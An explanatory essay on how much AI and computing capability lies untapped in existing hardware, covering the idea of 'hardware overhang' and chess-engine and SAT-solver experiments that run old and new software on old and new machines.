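# How much capability lies latent in existing hardware awaiting better algorithms

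## What latent capability in hardware means

Latent capability in hardware is the performance a computer could deliver if it ran better software. In 1997, for example, Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 chips built only for chess, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Home computers running the programs of the time could not play at that level. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 article, describes a 2019 experiment that limited Stockfish 8, a much later chess program, to the number of positions slower machines could examine. At the speed of a 486, a desktop processor from 1994, the program still reached Kasparov's rating, a gain due entirely to better software.

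The same question applies to the machines that run AI systems now. If better algorithms could get much more out of them, AI can improve a great deal without new chips, and policies that restrict chips will restrain it less than they seem to. If not, further progress will require more or better hardware.

### Compute and algorithmic gain

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a program uses, or that a stock of chips can supply. AI researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. Writers often confuse FLOP, which is an amount, with FLOP per second, which is a rate. A chip that performs 10^12 FLOP per second supplies 10^15 FLOP in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes.

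An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare programs. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers until the network does well on examples. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs. Training and inference require different amounts of computation, so any statement about efficiency has to specify which one it concerns. The chess result above concerns the computation used to play, while most estimates for language models concern the computation used in training.

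The algorithmic gain, G, is the factor by which better software cuts the compute needed for a fixed level of performance:

G = C_old / C_new, at equal performance

Here C_old is the compute that the older software needs to reach some score, and C_new is the compute that the newer software needs to reach it. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain since a reference date, or G × C. It is how much compute someone still using the old software would need to get the same results.

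Suppose an old program needs 100 units of compute to score 60 on a benchmark, and a new one needs 25 units. The gain is 100 / 25 = 4. Suppose also that every doubling of compute adds five points with either program.

| Compute used | Score with old software | Score with new software |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 | 55 | 65 |
| 100 | 60 | 70 |
| 200 | 65 | 75 |
| 400 | 70 | 80 |

An owner of 100 units of compute who needs only a score of 60 can now get it with 25 units. An owner who uses all 100 gets a score of 70, which used to require 400 units, the effective compute (4 × 100). Both the saving and the improvement come from the same shift. On a graph of score against compute, the new software moves the whole curve to the left, so S_new(C) = S_old(G × C), where G is 4 in this example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains software progress with the same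 picture. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) draws a related distinction between the level of an AI system's performance and its speed, and notes that hardware and software can each raise both.

A large gain in compute need not produce a large gain in capability. In the example, each doubling of compute adds five points, so a fourfold gain, or two doublings, adds ten. If each doubling added half a point, the fourfold gain would add only one. A figure such as "four times more efficient" is therefore of little use for estimating how much better a machine could perform unless we also know how steeply performance rises with compute.

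The picture can fail in other ways, and Epoch AI calls it oversimplified. It assumes, for one thing, that the two curves are parallel. If the new software in the example gained ten points per doubling instead of five, while still scoring 60 with 25 units, it would reach 70 with 50 units. The old software needs 400 units to reach 70, so the gain at that score would be eight. At a score of 50 it would be only two. The curves would cross at 6.25 units and a score of 40, and the old software would be better on any smaller budget. The gain then depends on scale, so no single value of G describes it, and an invention that greatly improves results on a large machine might be of no use to the owner of a small one.

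Distillation, the practice of training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows the difference between the two readings of the curve. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. But as Epoch AI points out, a developer whose largest training run used 10^25 FLOP cannot use distillation to exceed that run's capability with the same 10^25 FLOP. The larger model has to be trained first, and the usual accounts leave out the compute used to train it.

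### Three meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI often call unused capacity an overhang, and they apply the word to at least three different situations.

A hardware overhang, in the sense most relevant here, exists when hardware could support much more capability than current algorithms achieve on it. Some writers call it an algorithmic or compute overhang. *Measuring hardware overhang* uses the term this way, for sufficient compute paired with suboptimal algorithms. For a given machine, task and time limit, the overhang is the difference between the best score any possible program could achieve and the best score known programs achieve. Nobody knows how to calculate the first score for a task as complicated as chess, let alone for general reasoning, but a later program can provide a lower bound. Stockfish 8 provides one for chess on a 486, and a better program would raise it. No later program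 exists yet for a machine built this year, so its overhang must be projected.

"Overhang" can also mean a surplus of chips on which a finished AI system could run in many copies. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. Owners could then run the new software on their existing machines, and many more systems would soon follow the first. If the hardware is still expensive when the software arrives, there will be few systems at first. Neural networks make the surplus more likely because training one takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it, so a cluster big enough to train a network can afterwards run many copies.

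Lastly, an overhang can build up during a halt in training. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, whoever resumes will have more hardware than the last models used, and the next step may be unusually large, though the software may not have changed at all. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which does not tie abundant cheap hardware to a halt, warns that it lets more organizations afford to build a superintelligent system and, in the worst case, could let anyone with a personal computer do so. As a remedy, the author considers having large, well-funded teams keep buying frontier hardware so that one of them builds such a system first, but concedes that this might speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe.

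These situations can occur separately. A world with perfect algorithms and far more chips than it needs could run many more copies of a model, but better software would add nothing. A laboratory whose only computer is fully occupied by a poor program could improve the program but has no room for another copy. The situations are also measured differently. The first requires an estimate of how far software can still improve, the second requires the number of chips and the computation used by one running model, and the third requires the growth in the chip stock over the length of the halt. The situations also interact, since an algorithm that cuts the computation needed for inference tenfold lets the same chips run ten times as many copies.

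### Origins of the idea

The early literature was mostly about copies. It grew out of an older argument, made by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others, that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) sets out the argument: within several decades, computers will exceed the human brain's processing power at low cost. Somebody will probably write the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060.

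Critics attacked the middle step, arguing that people could have a fast computer without knowing how to make it intelligent. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right. Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), compares two cases. If software is the easy part, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as researchers can barely afford the hardware for it. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so further growth can go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the hard part, hardware will keep improving long past the level a human-level AI requires. When researchers find the missing idea, this "hardware overhang" will let them run many copies, or fast or large versions, almost at once. A late arrival would therefore be more abrupt than an early one, and Sandberg thought it hard to argue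 coherently for one both late and smooth.

The talk also looked at whether better hardware improves AI. Sandberg's account mentions real benefits in chess, text processing and computer vision, but adds that better software often produced bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had risen a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not risen as radically. His explanation was that the important inventions come one after another and extra researchers do little to speed them up. This is evidence for a software bottleneck, but it doesn't show how much a given computer could do without that bottleneck.

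*Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, uses a second name for the idea, "computing overhang", and describes how an overhang would form if computing power kept doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence proved very hard to find. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known treatment in *Superintelligence*, published the same year. He treats the speed of AI progress as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the resistance of the problem to that effort. Hardware could make recalcitrance low, because a project that had just reached human-level software might buy orders of magnitude more computing power, or find it already installed. Bostrom uses a separate term, "algorithm overhang", for enhancements that people have already designed and a new system could adopt, which he thought possible but perhaps less likely. This term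 is narrower than untapped improvement in general, most of which nobody has designed yet.

In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, one participant objected that if extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers should already be using it before their systems reach human level, so the surplus should be gone by the time it could cause a jump in capability. Another replied that a system might become able to use its resources only at some threshold, but admitted that the threshold itself would need explaining. The objection is strong for idle chips, which anyone with money can put to work, but much weaker for undiscovered algorithms, because developers can't use an improvement nobody has thought of.

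Later writers have given more weight to untapped improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that become dramatically more capable through software improvements on existing hardware, and notes that this progress would not have to wait for factories.

### From past machines to present ones

The argument that today's computers have a large overhang generalizes from cases like the 486. Its owners in 1994 could not know what the machine was capable of because the program that would reveal it did not exist yet, and owners of current machines are in the same position. *Measuring hardware overhang* makes this generalization explicitly. It finds a margin of two to three orders of magnitude in chess and predicts that future algorithms will gain a similar factor from present hardware.

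That step needs more support than a record of past success. Every machine has a best possible program for a given task, so each improvement leaves less room for the next. A long run of gains would be expected whether most of the room for improvement remained or programmers had nearly exhausted it. The chess experiment's author suspected diminishing returns on very slow machines, where any algorithm can do only so much.

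New algorithms may also not suit old hardware. Neural-network chess programs can outplay classical ones on modern equipment, but they lose more of their strength on slow processors without graphics chips, and some are too big to run on an old machine at all. Older 32-bit processors can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, which rules out larger models regardless of design. If the next important algorithm depends on a kind of chip not yet made in quantity, much of today's hardware will be useless for it, and the overhang will be smaller than an estimate based on counting operations.

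Scale-dependent gains make the historical record harder to interpret. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress in AI software may come from a few inventions whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. If so, developers achieved these gains partly by building bigger machines, and the full gains were never available on smaller ones. Better training data also complicates the record. A network retrained today on an old computer may do well because of text that people or other models have produced since the computer was new. The hardware could always have used such data, but its first owners didn't have it.

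*Modeling Progress in AI* notes that faster hardware also speeds up algorithmic research indirectly, because researchers can run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, in the same time. People working only on 486s might have needed far longer to develop a program as good as Stockfish 8. An overhang that is clear in hindsight may therefore have been out of reach for people who had only that hardware. Forecasters need to estimate the size of the overhang separately from the time needed to find the software that would use it.

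Chess may also be an unusually favorable example, because it has fixed rules, an agreed rating scale and a history of programs going back to the 1950s. Few other tasks are so easy to measure. *Measuring hardware overhang* proposes similar tests for voice and image recognition, but cautions that many problems will probably hit limits of memory and waiting time, and that probably no algorithm could get an Atari to drive a car.

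## Running old and new chess programs on the same machine

Hardware and chess programs improved together for decades, so the rise in computer chess ratings does not show how much each contributed. A swap experiment separates the two by running old programs on new hardware and new programs on old hardware. Chess suits this method partly because many old programs still run. Researchers have also applied it to programs that solve logic problems.

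The experimenter first needs a score that stays comparable from one program and machine to another. The next job is to measure that score in four cells:

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | A | B |
| New software | C | D |

A and D are historical ratings, which programs earned on the machines of their day, and B and C come from the swaps. The last step is to divide the total improvement, D − A, between hardware and software.

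Few of these experiments use an old computer. A chess program chooses a move by examining positions, called nodes, that could arise from the current one. If experimenters know how many nodes per second an old machine could examine, they can limit a modern machine to that rate or cut the program's thinking time to match.

### Elo ratings

The usual score is the Elo rating. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is x points above the opponent's, the player's expected share of the points, in the form given by Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, is

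p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

Equal players each score half the points in a match on average. A player with a lead of 200 rating points scores about 76%, and one with a lead of 400 scores about 91%. Experimenters play a match and use the formula in reverse to convert the result into a rating difference.

Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore has a definite meaning only within the group of players that produced it. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of chess programs written by AI agents, warns that the human ratings of FIDE (the world chess federation), the machine ratings of CCRL (a computer chess rating list) and the results of home-made test matches use the same unit but are on different scales. In the study, every program played the same panel of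 opponents at the same speed.

Any claim that a program "reaches Kasparov's level" compares a rating from a machine list with one from the human list, and may be off by an unknown amount. Deep Blue's strength is uncertain too. AI Impacts points out that winning the 1997 match does not show that it had a higher rating than Kasparov. Regan rated both sides by comparing their moves with a later program's analysis, and got 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue and 2585 ± 260 for Kasparov.

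The rating scale may also have a ceiling. Nearly everyone believes that chess is a draw with perfect play. Regan argues that if a strong program can already draw a fair share of its games against any opponent, no opponent's rating can rise far above the program's. Close to that limit, even a large improvement in play adds few rating points.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose the old program scores 2000 on the old machine and 2300 on the new one, while the new program scores 2400 and 3000, respectively. The total improvement is 1000 points. If the hardware is replaced first, it adds 300 points and the software then adds 700. If the software is replaced first, it adds 400 points and the hardware then adds 600. The hardware's share of the improvement is therefore 30% or 60%, depending on the order, even though the four scores are the same.

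The answers differ because the new program gains more from the new machine than the old program does. Together the two changes add 300 points more than the sum of their separate effects on the old system. If that surplus, D − B − C + A, were zero, the order of the changes would not matter.

A common solution is to average over both orders:

hardware's points = [(B − A) + (D − C)] / 2

software's points = [(C − A) + (D − B)] / 2

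In the example, hardware gets 450 points and software 550. Averaging splits the surplus equally between them, which is a convention rather than a finding about chess, so a careful report also includes all four ratings.

The contributions of software and hardware can also be measured in doublings of compute. If the old program needs G times as much compute to play as well as the new one, and the new machine is H times as fast as the old one, software contributed log₂ G doublings and hardware contributed log₂ H. Dividing each number by their sum gives its share of the progress. This method avoids some of the problems with the Elo scale, but the result still depends on the level of play at which the experimenter measures G.

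### Slowing down Stockfish 8

*Measuring hardware overhang* tested how well a new chess program would play on old hardware. Hippke simulated 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slowed copies of it and several older programs. He then converted the number of positions searched into millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and matched MIPS to calendar years. Stockfish 8 had an Elo rating of about 3400 at 100,000 MIPS and below 3000 at a few thousand. It reached 2850, taken as Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 100 MHz 486, which is rated at 70 MIPS.

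Hippke repeated the work in July 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, with a method that others could reproduce. CCRL rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on a processor that examined about 777,000 positions per second. At 15 minutes for 40 moves, the program had 22.5 seconds per move, so the rating corresponds to about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke then ran a series of matches between copies of the program, in which each copy played an opponent with half its time, through twelve halvings. The early matches had 100 games each, and the later ones had 1,000.

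| Thousand positions per move | Elo | Lost in this halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 |

The numbers are noisy, but successive halvings of compute tended to lower the rating by larger amounts. The first four together lowered it by 97 points and the last four by 899. Chess programmers often say that doubling the compute adds about 70 points, which is roughly true only in the middle of the table. The point at which the gain falls below 70 also varies between programs. Houdini 3, a program from 2013, gained fewer than 70 points per doubling only above 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 reached that point at about 1 million.

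Kasparov's level falls between two rows, at about 80,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second in 1997, according to *Chess*, an article on the blog Coding Horror. At three minutes per move, that is 36 billion positions, about 450,000 times the 80,000. The ratio shows how much more selectively the later program searches, but it doesn't measure algorithmic gain, because Deep Blue's special chips and a home processor do different work for each position.

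The rerun also changed how Hippke estimated the speed of old machines. MIPS ratings count instructions but leave out delays such as waiting for memory, so Hippke switched to published measurements of Stockfish 8's search speed on real computers: 1,000 positions per second on a 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999 and 71 million on a good home processor from 2021. With the new conversion, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on the home hardware of 1997 instead of 1994. Home computers running the programs of their time reached that level in about 2006, so the overhang was still around ten years at most.

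The revised date is less certain than the table. At 22.5 seconds per move, examining 80,000 positions requires only about 3,600 per second. The 1995 Pentium was faster than that, and a forum post in *Stockfish Handicap Matches* gives about 4,000 per second for a 66 MHz 486. These speeds would put Kasparov's level in 1995 or earlier, whereas a date of 1997 fits a pace of about one second per move. Zenmastur and Lejeune (2020), in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, likewise discuss an estimated rating of 2900 to 2950 for the newer Stockfish 11 on a 75 MHz Pentium. Hippke cautions that the speeds matched to early years could be wrong by a factor of a few. The evidence allows little more precision than "the mid-1990s".

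Hippke first called Stockfish 8 the strongest program of 2020, but it came out in 2016. The experiment therefore shows what software written by 2016 could do on older machines, and later versions would do better.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Slowing down a new program leaves cell B empty. Hippke filled it by running an old program on faster hardware in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, using a good home processor from each year that cost less than $1,000. The 2013 processor examined 10 million positions per second and the 2021 processor examined 78 million, about eight times as many.

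Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to play as well as Stockfish 13. The eightfold hardware gain alone raised its rating by 189 Elo points. The rating gap between the two versions was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke divided 189 by each gap and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress and software the rest.

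Those percentages have the wrong denominator. A rating list compares two versions on the same machine, so the 379 points measure software alone. Adding the hardware's 189 points gives a total of 568, of which hardware supplied 33%. With the larger gap, the hardware share falls to 23%. The 32-fold software gain is five doublings and the eightfold hardware gain is three, so software supplied five of the eight doublings.

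| Calculation | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Hippke, 379-point gap | 50% | 50% |
| Hippke, 631-point gap | 30% | 70% |
| Corrected, 379-point gap | 33% | 67% |
| Corrected, 631-point gap | 23% | 77% |
| Doublings of compute | 37.5% | 62.5% |

If three doublings are worth 189 points, each is worth 63, so the five doublings that Stockfish 3 needed to catch up should be worth about 315. That is fairly close to the CCRL gap but only half the gap in the team's own tests. The best-supported estimate is therefore that software contributed about two thirds of the improvement over those eight years.

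Adding 189 to 379 assumes that Stockfish 13 would gain as much from the faster machine as Stockfish 3 did, but Hippke did not report Stockfish 13's gain. Stronger programs usually gain less from extra compute. If Stockfish 13 gained only 100 points, the total would be 479, and hardware would account for 30% of it, averaged over the two orders of upgrading hardware and software. All the games allowed 30 seconds or less per side, and Hippke assumed that slower games would give similar results.

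Hippke's earlier estimate shows how easily such a calculation goes wrong without an experiment. In a discussion shortly before the match, Hippke attributed 700 points over eight years to software and 375 to hardware. Hippke based the hardware figure on a 400-fold rise in compute at 70 points per doubling, but a 400-fold rise is 8.6 doublings, which would be worth about 600 points. The two processors in the later experiment also differed only eightfold.

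Historical data can also suggest a larger role for hardware than a swap does. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) finds that computing power explains 49 to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It also finds that steady gains in performance required exponential growth in compute, which is consistent with a rating that rises by a fixed number of points with each doubling of compute. But programmers write for the machines they have. When faster computers and better programs arrive in the same years, an analysis based only on historical data may attribute improvements to the computers that came from the programs.

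### How a swap can mislead

Hippke had hoped to use a much older program than Stockfish 3. The first choice was Fritz, but versions before the 2001 one don't support the standard interface for automatic matches. Hippke instead used a converted version of Rebel 6.0, which belongs to a series that won the world computer championship in 1992, and ran it against Stockfish overnight. Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

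If one program wins every game, the result cannot be converted into a rating difference. Rebel had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, 1,129 points below Stockfish 13. At that gap, the Elo formula predicts that the weaker side will score about 1.5 points in 1,000 games. Hippke expected even fewer, one draw in 2,199 games, and calculated that collecting ten draws would take 15 days of computing. It takes less computing to handicap the stronger program until the match is even, or to connect the two through a chain of opponents of intermediate strength, as Hippke did with the slowed copies of Stockfish 8.

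Matches between versions of one program have the opposite fault of producing differences that are too large. The Stockfish team's tests, for example, gave a difference of 631 points, compared with 379 when many other programs took part. Related programs probably share weaknesses, so a small improvement wins more games between them than it would against unrelated programs. Regan quotes a 1990 paper by the programmer Hans Berliner and colleagues, who ran many such matches and remarked that projections had repeatedly overestimated real gains. The 46-point gain over version 17 reported in Stockfish's release notes for version 18 (2026) also comes from tests between the two versions, and adding up many such figures would exaggerate the progress.

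Memory seems to have little effect on playing strength as long as the program fits. Hippke's first experiment kept memory constant, which is unrealistic for a 486 with 4 to 8 megabytes. However, Stockfish uses most of its memory to store positions it has already examined, and changing the size of that store seems to change its rating by only a few points. Tables of perfect play for endings with up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes but add only about 50 points, and Hippke's matches did not use them. The neural network in Stockfish 12 took up roughly 20 megabytes, too much for an ordinary 486, though Zenmastur recalls expensive machines of the period that might have held it.

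Running a program on hardware it wasn't tuned for can make it play worse, whether the program is newer or older than the machine. Hippke notes that programmers had to recompile Stockfish 8 for older instruction sets and that a version designed for an old processor might run a few times faster. Developers also test their changes mainly in fast games on modern machines, at a few million positions per move, so nobody has optimized play at 10,000. Both facts suggest that the old hardware could do more than the experiments show. Similarly, an old program on a new machine may be unable to use several processor cores or newer instructions. The method of slowing a program down can also weaken it. Drost (2020), in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, calls a fixed limit on positions a compromise, because the program can't save effort on easy moves and spend it on hard ones.

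### Adapting to bigger computers

Hippke's 2021 experiments responded to *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), in which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered prizes of up to $10,000. Christiano wanted to know how easily software improves when people invest in it. He saw that the usual figures for progress do not separate new programs that are better on any machine from those that are better mainly because programmers designed them for large machines that their predecessors did not have.

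He proposed two matches between leading programs from different periods, such as the 1995 world champion Fritz and a current Stockfish. One match gives the old program the hardware of its time and reduces the new program's compute until the two play equally well. The other gives the new program modern hardware and increases the old program's compute until it catches up. Suppose the new program needs 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old program needs 10,000 times the modern machine's compute. The algorithmic gain is then 100-fold at the old level of play and 10,000-fold at the new level. The old machine's owners could have used the 100-fold gain. The remaining factor of 100 comes from adaptation to bigger computers.

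The match on old hardware matters most for latent capability. Christiano warned that it may understate what software can do, since people stop improving programs for machines they no longer use. He also asked experimenters to use only as much memory as the old machine had, and to leave out, or at least measure, any stored knowledge that took more compute to produce than the machine's owners had available.

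Recent measurements suggest that adaptation is a large part of the total. Kominek's *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core* (late 2025) compared Stockfish 17.1, released that year, with a version from 2011. The new program played as well when searching about 8,000 positions per move as the old one did with 4 million, a ratio of about 500. With no more than 33,000 positions per move, it equaled the old program at 256 million, a ratio of nearly 8,000. Each doubling of the new program's search was worth about three doublings of the old program's.

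Part of this comparison rests on estimates, because playing the old program at such depth would have taken too long. A related forum discussion reaches the same conclusion from projected curves. In it, Blass and Kominek consider matches in which the number of positions the old program may search grows with the square of the new program's number. Kominek projected a tie when the new program searches 10,000 positions and the old one 10 million, and a growing lead for the new program beyond that. Researchers also look for this kind of scale-dependent gain in language models.

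The number of positions examined is an imperfect measure of compute because programs can take different amounts of time per position. *The future of computer chess* (Zhukov and syzygy, 2025) discusses an estimate that Stockfish 17.1 examines about 35% as many positions per second as Stockfish 6. If a similar difference applied to the 2011 version, the 500-fold gain in positions would be about a 170-fold gain in computing time.

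### Matches with a large handicap

Several people have tested software progress by giving an old chess program far more compute than a new one. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, did this after hearing two strong players credit all recent progress in chess programs to faster computers. He ran Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two. Silver played only six games because he had to enter every move by hand. That is enough to refute the claim that software had not improved, but too few games to measure the gain.

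Stronger evidence comes from a match that Roman Zhukov described in the same thread as Drost's comments. Zhukov ran both programs on one core of the same processor. He gave Fruit 2.1, a leading program of 2005, 140 minutes plus 40 seconds per move, and gave a development version of Stockfish from April 2020 eight seconds plus 0.04 seconds per move. Fruit examined an average of 275 million positions per move and Stockfish 187,000. Over 100 games, Stockfish won 52, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of about 151 Elo points.

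Judging by the two programs' average speeds, Fruit had about 1,100 times as much computing time and still lost. The algorithmic gain over 15 years was therefore more than 1,100-fold at that level of play, or ten doublings. This rate of at least one doubling every 18 months is close to the five doublings in eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. But Fruit's author probably never designed it to run at that scale. In Christiano's terms, the figure includes adaptation, and the gain was probably smaller for someone with a 2005 computer and a normal time limit.

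The result set off an argument in 2025. In *The future of computer chess*, the programmer Christopher Whittington said most of this progress was possible only because machines had gained memory and speed. A very fast search, for example, builds knowledge of a position in its first milliseconds and then uses it to guide the rest. Ronald de Man, who posts as syzygy, replied that versions of Stockfish without neural networks would run well on a 2005 computer. He had 2 gigabytes of memory that year and thought 512 megabytes would be more than enough. De Man has the better case for machines of that age, since the program in Zhukov's match did not need much memory or have to search many positions.

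Whittington's point applies more strongly to much older machines. Another participant, Thorsten Czub, asked whether modern programmers could beat the Mephisto Nigel Short, a chess computer from the early 1990s with an 8-bit processor, 64 kilobytes of program storage and 8 kilobytes of working memory. It is rated 1950 on a Swedish list. A forum member guessed that current knowledge would add at least 200 points on the same hardware, but that nobody would do the work unpaid. Hippke's first experiment also showed less room for improvement on machines as old as the 386.

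### Neural networks that old machines could not have trained

Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network since version 12, so the comparison between versions 3 and 13 includes knowledge that programmers did not write by hand. The Stockfish project reports that its new process for training such networks can use over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program. An owner of a 1990s computer could not have produced that data, even with the complete training program.

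Running a network takes much less. In 2024 FIDE and Google announced a contest for chess programs that play well without powerful computers. It allowed only 64 kilobytes for the program and 5 megabytes of working memory, about as much memory as an ordinary 486 had. Zhukov lists Minifish, whose neural network fits within the limit, as the winner, although a participant in the forum thread *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* thought that only a traditional program with hand-written evaluation could win. The contest shows that a useful network can fit in a small memory, but because it did not use old processors, it doesn't show how fast such a network would run on them.

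Leela's networks are much larger. Hippke estimated that Leela would reach about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 would need only half as much compute for the same rating. Go programs depend even more heavily on training. A commenter on Christiano's question reported that KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, and that older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. The commenter credited this mostly to hardware that had made training practical, since the search methods were old.

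Christiano replied that progress in neural networks and in other software might still be related, so evidence from chess should be given some weight. Kominek doubts that anyone can fully separate the causes. In a later part of *The future of computer chess*, he writes that Stockfish's developers test their changes on what is effectively a supercomputer, though most users run the program on laptops and phones. The finished program needs very little hardware, but its developers could not have made it using phones alone. A swap experiment starts with an existing program, so it leaves out the computing used to develop the program and train its network.

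## What other fields of computing show

The chess experiments mostly simulated old computers by slowing down new ones, but logic researchers have run modern programs on a real machine from 1999. Optimization and the factoring of large numbers have even longer records, which show more clearly how the value of a new method depends on the size of the problem.

### The SAT time leap challenge

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values for a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition, called a clause, offers alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For example, the clauses "A or B", "not A or B" and "not B or C" all hold if B and C are true. A problem with 100 variables has more than 10^30 combinations of values, and the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially in the worst case.

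The standard method of the early 1990s, DPLL (named after its inventors, Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), guesses a value, works out what follows from it, and backs up when it meets a contradiction. In the late 1990s, programmers began to replace it with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL program traces each contradiction to the guesses that caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination, so it doesn't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the search.

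In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared new solvers on old hardware with old solvers on new hardware. Team SW ran solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and Team HW ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 Xeon server. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. They also ran each team's solvers on the other team's machine, so the experiment covered all four combinations of old and new solvers and hardware.

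| Solver | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Average, old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average, new solvers | 94 | 191 |

Team SW's solvers solved 94 problems on average, and Team HW's solved 80. If a problem counts as solved when any member of the team solved it, the teams tied at 124. Under the averaging rule from the chess section, software accounts for 55% of the total improvement for the average solver and exactly half for the pooled results.

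On the 1999 machine, twenty years of better software raised the average number of problems solved per solver from 53 to 94, and the pooled total from 87 to 124. This is about as direct a measurement of latent capability as anyone has made. The new solvers did much better on the new machine, where they averaged 191.

The benefit of faster hardware varied widely between programs. On hardware twenty years newer, Grasp solved three more problems and siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race and solved the most problems on the Xeon, but the fewest of the three new solvers on the Pentium. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but suspected that strong tuning for modern hardware was one cause.

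They also tested a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written each method in the same style and without hardware tricks. On the 2019 machine, Knuth's DPLL solver solved four problems and his CDCL solver 98. On the 1999 machine the two solved six and 31. Clause learning was therefore worth 25 extra problems on the old computer and 94 on the new one. (A preprocessor that simplified the problems first narrowed the gap on the new machine, to 45 against 104.)

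### How the choice of problems affects the result

Fichte and colleagues tried other collections before choosing the 200 problems. The first was from 1992–93, and Glucose solved nearly all of it in less than a second per problem on modern hardware. A larger collection of more than 50,000 problems was also too easy, with an average of 0.36 seconds per solved problem. Some recent competition problems, on the other hand, were too large to run on the old machine. The researchers settled on a set graded by difficulty and drawn mainly from competitions in 2009 and 2012, on which Glucose needed 86 seconds on average.

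A different choice of problems could have changed the winner. A problem that takes a new solver less than a second on a Xeon would probably take it well under 900 seconds on a Pentium III, so Team SW would have scored close to the maximum on the easy collections. It would have scored nothing on the largest competition problems, because the Pentium III lacked the memory for them. The experimenters excluded those problems, which were the cases in which only better hardware would have helped.

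Programmers had often used this set of problems to tune their solvers, which may have given the newer programs an advantage. The new solvers together solved 198 of the 200 problems on the new machine, so the set left almost no room to measure further progress.

The old team may also be weaker than the best of its time, because the source code of siege seems to be lost and BerkMin, a successful rival, would not run on a modern operating system. Counting solved problems also doesn't measure the algorithmic gain in units of compute. The new processor's top clock speed was about 6.4 times the old one's, but clock speed leaves out most of the improvement in twenty years of processor design.

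### Optimization solvers

Speedup factors are available for optimization software. Linear programming finds the best value of a weighted sum, such as profit, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as hours of labor or tons of steel. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open, which makes the problem much harder. A solver typically starts by solving the linear problem without the whole-number rule. If a quantity that must be whole comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part.

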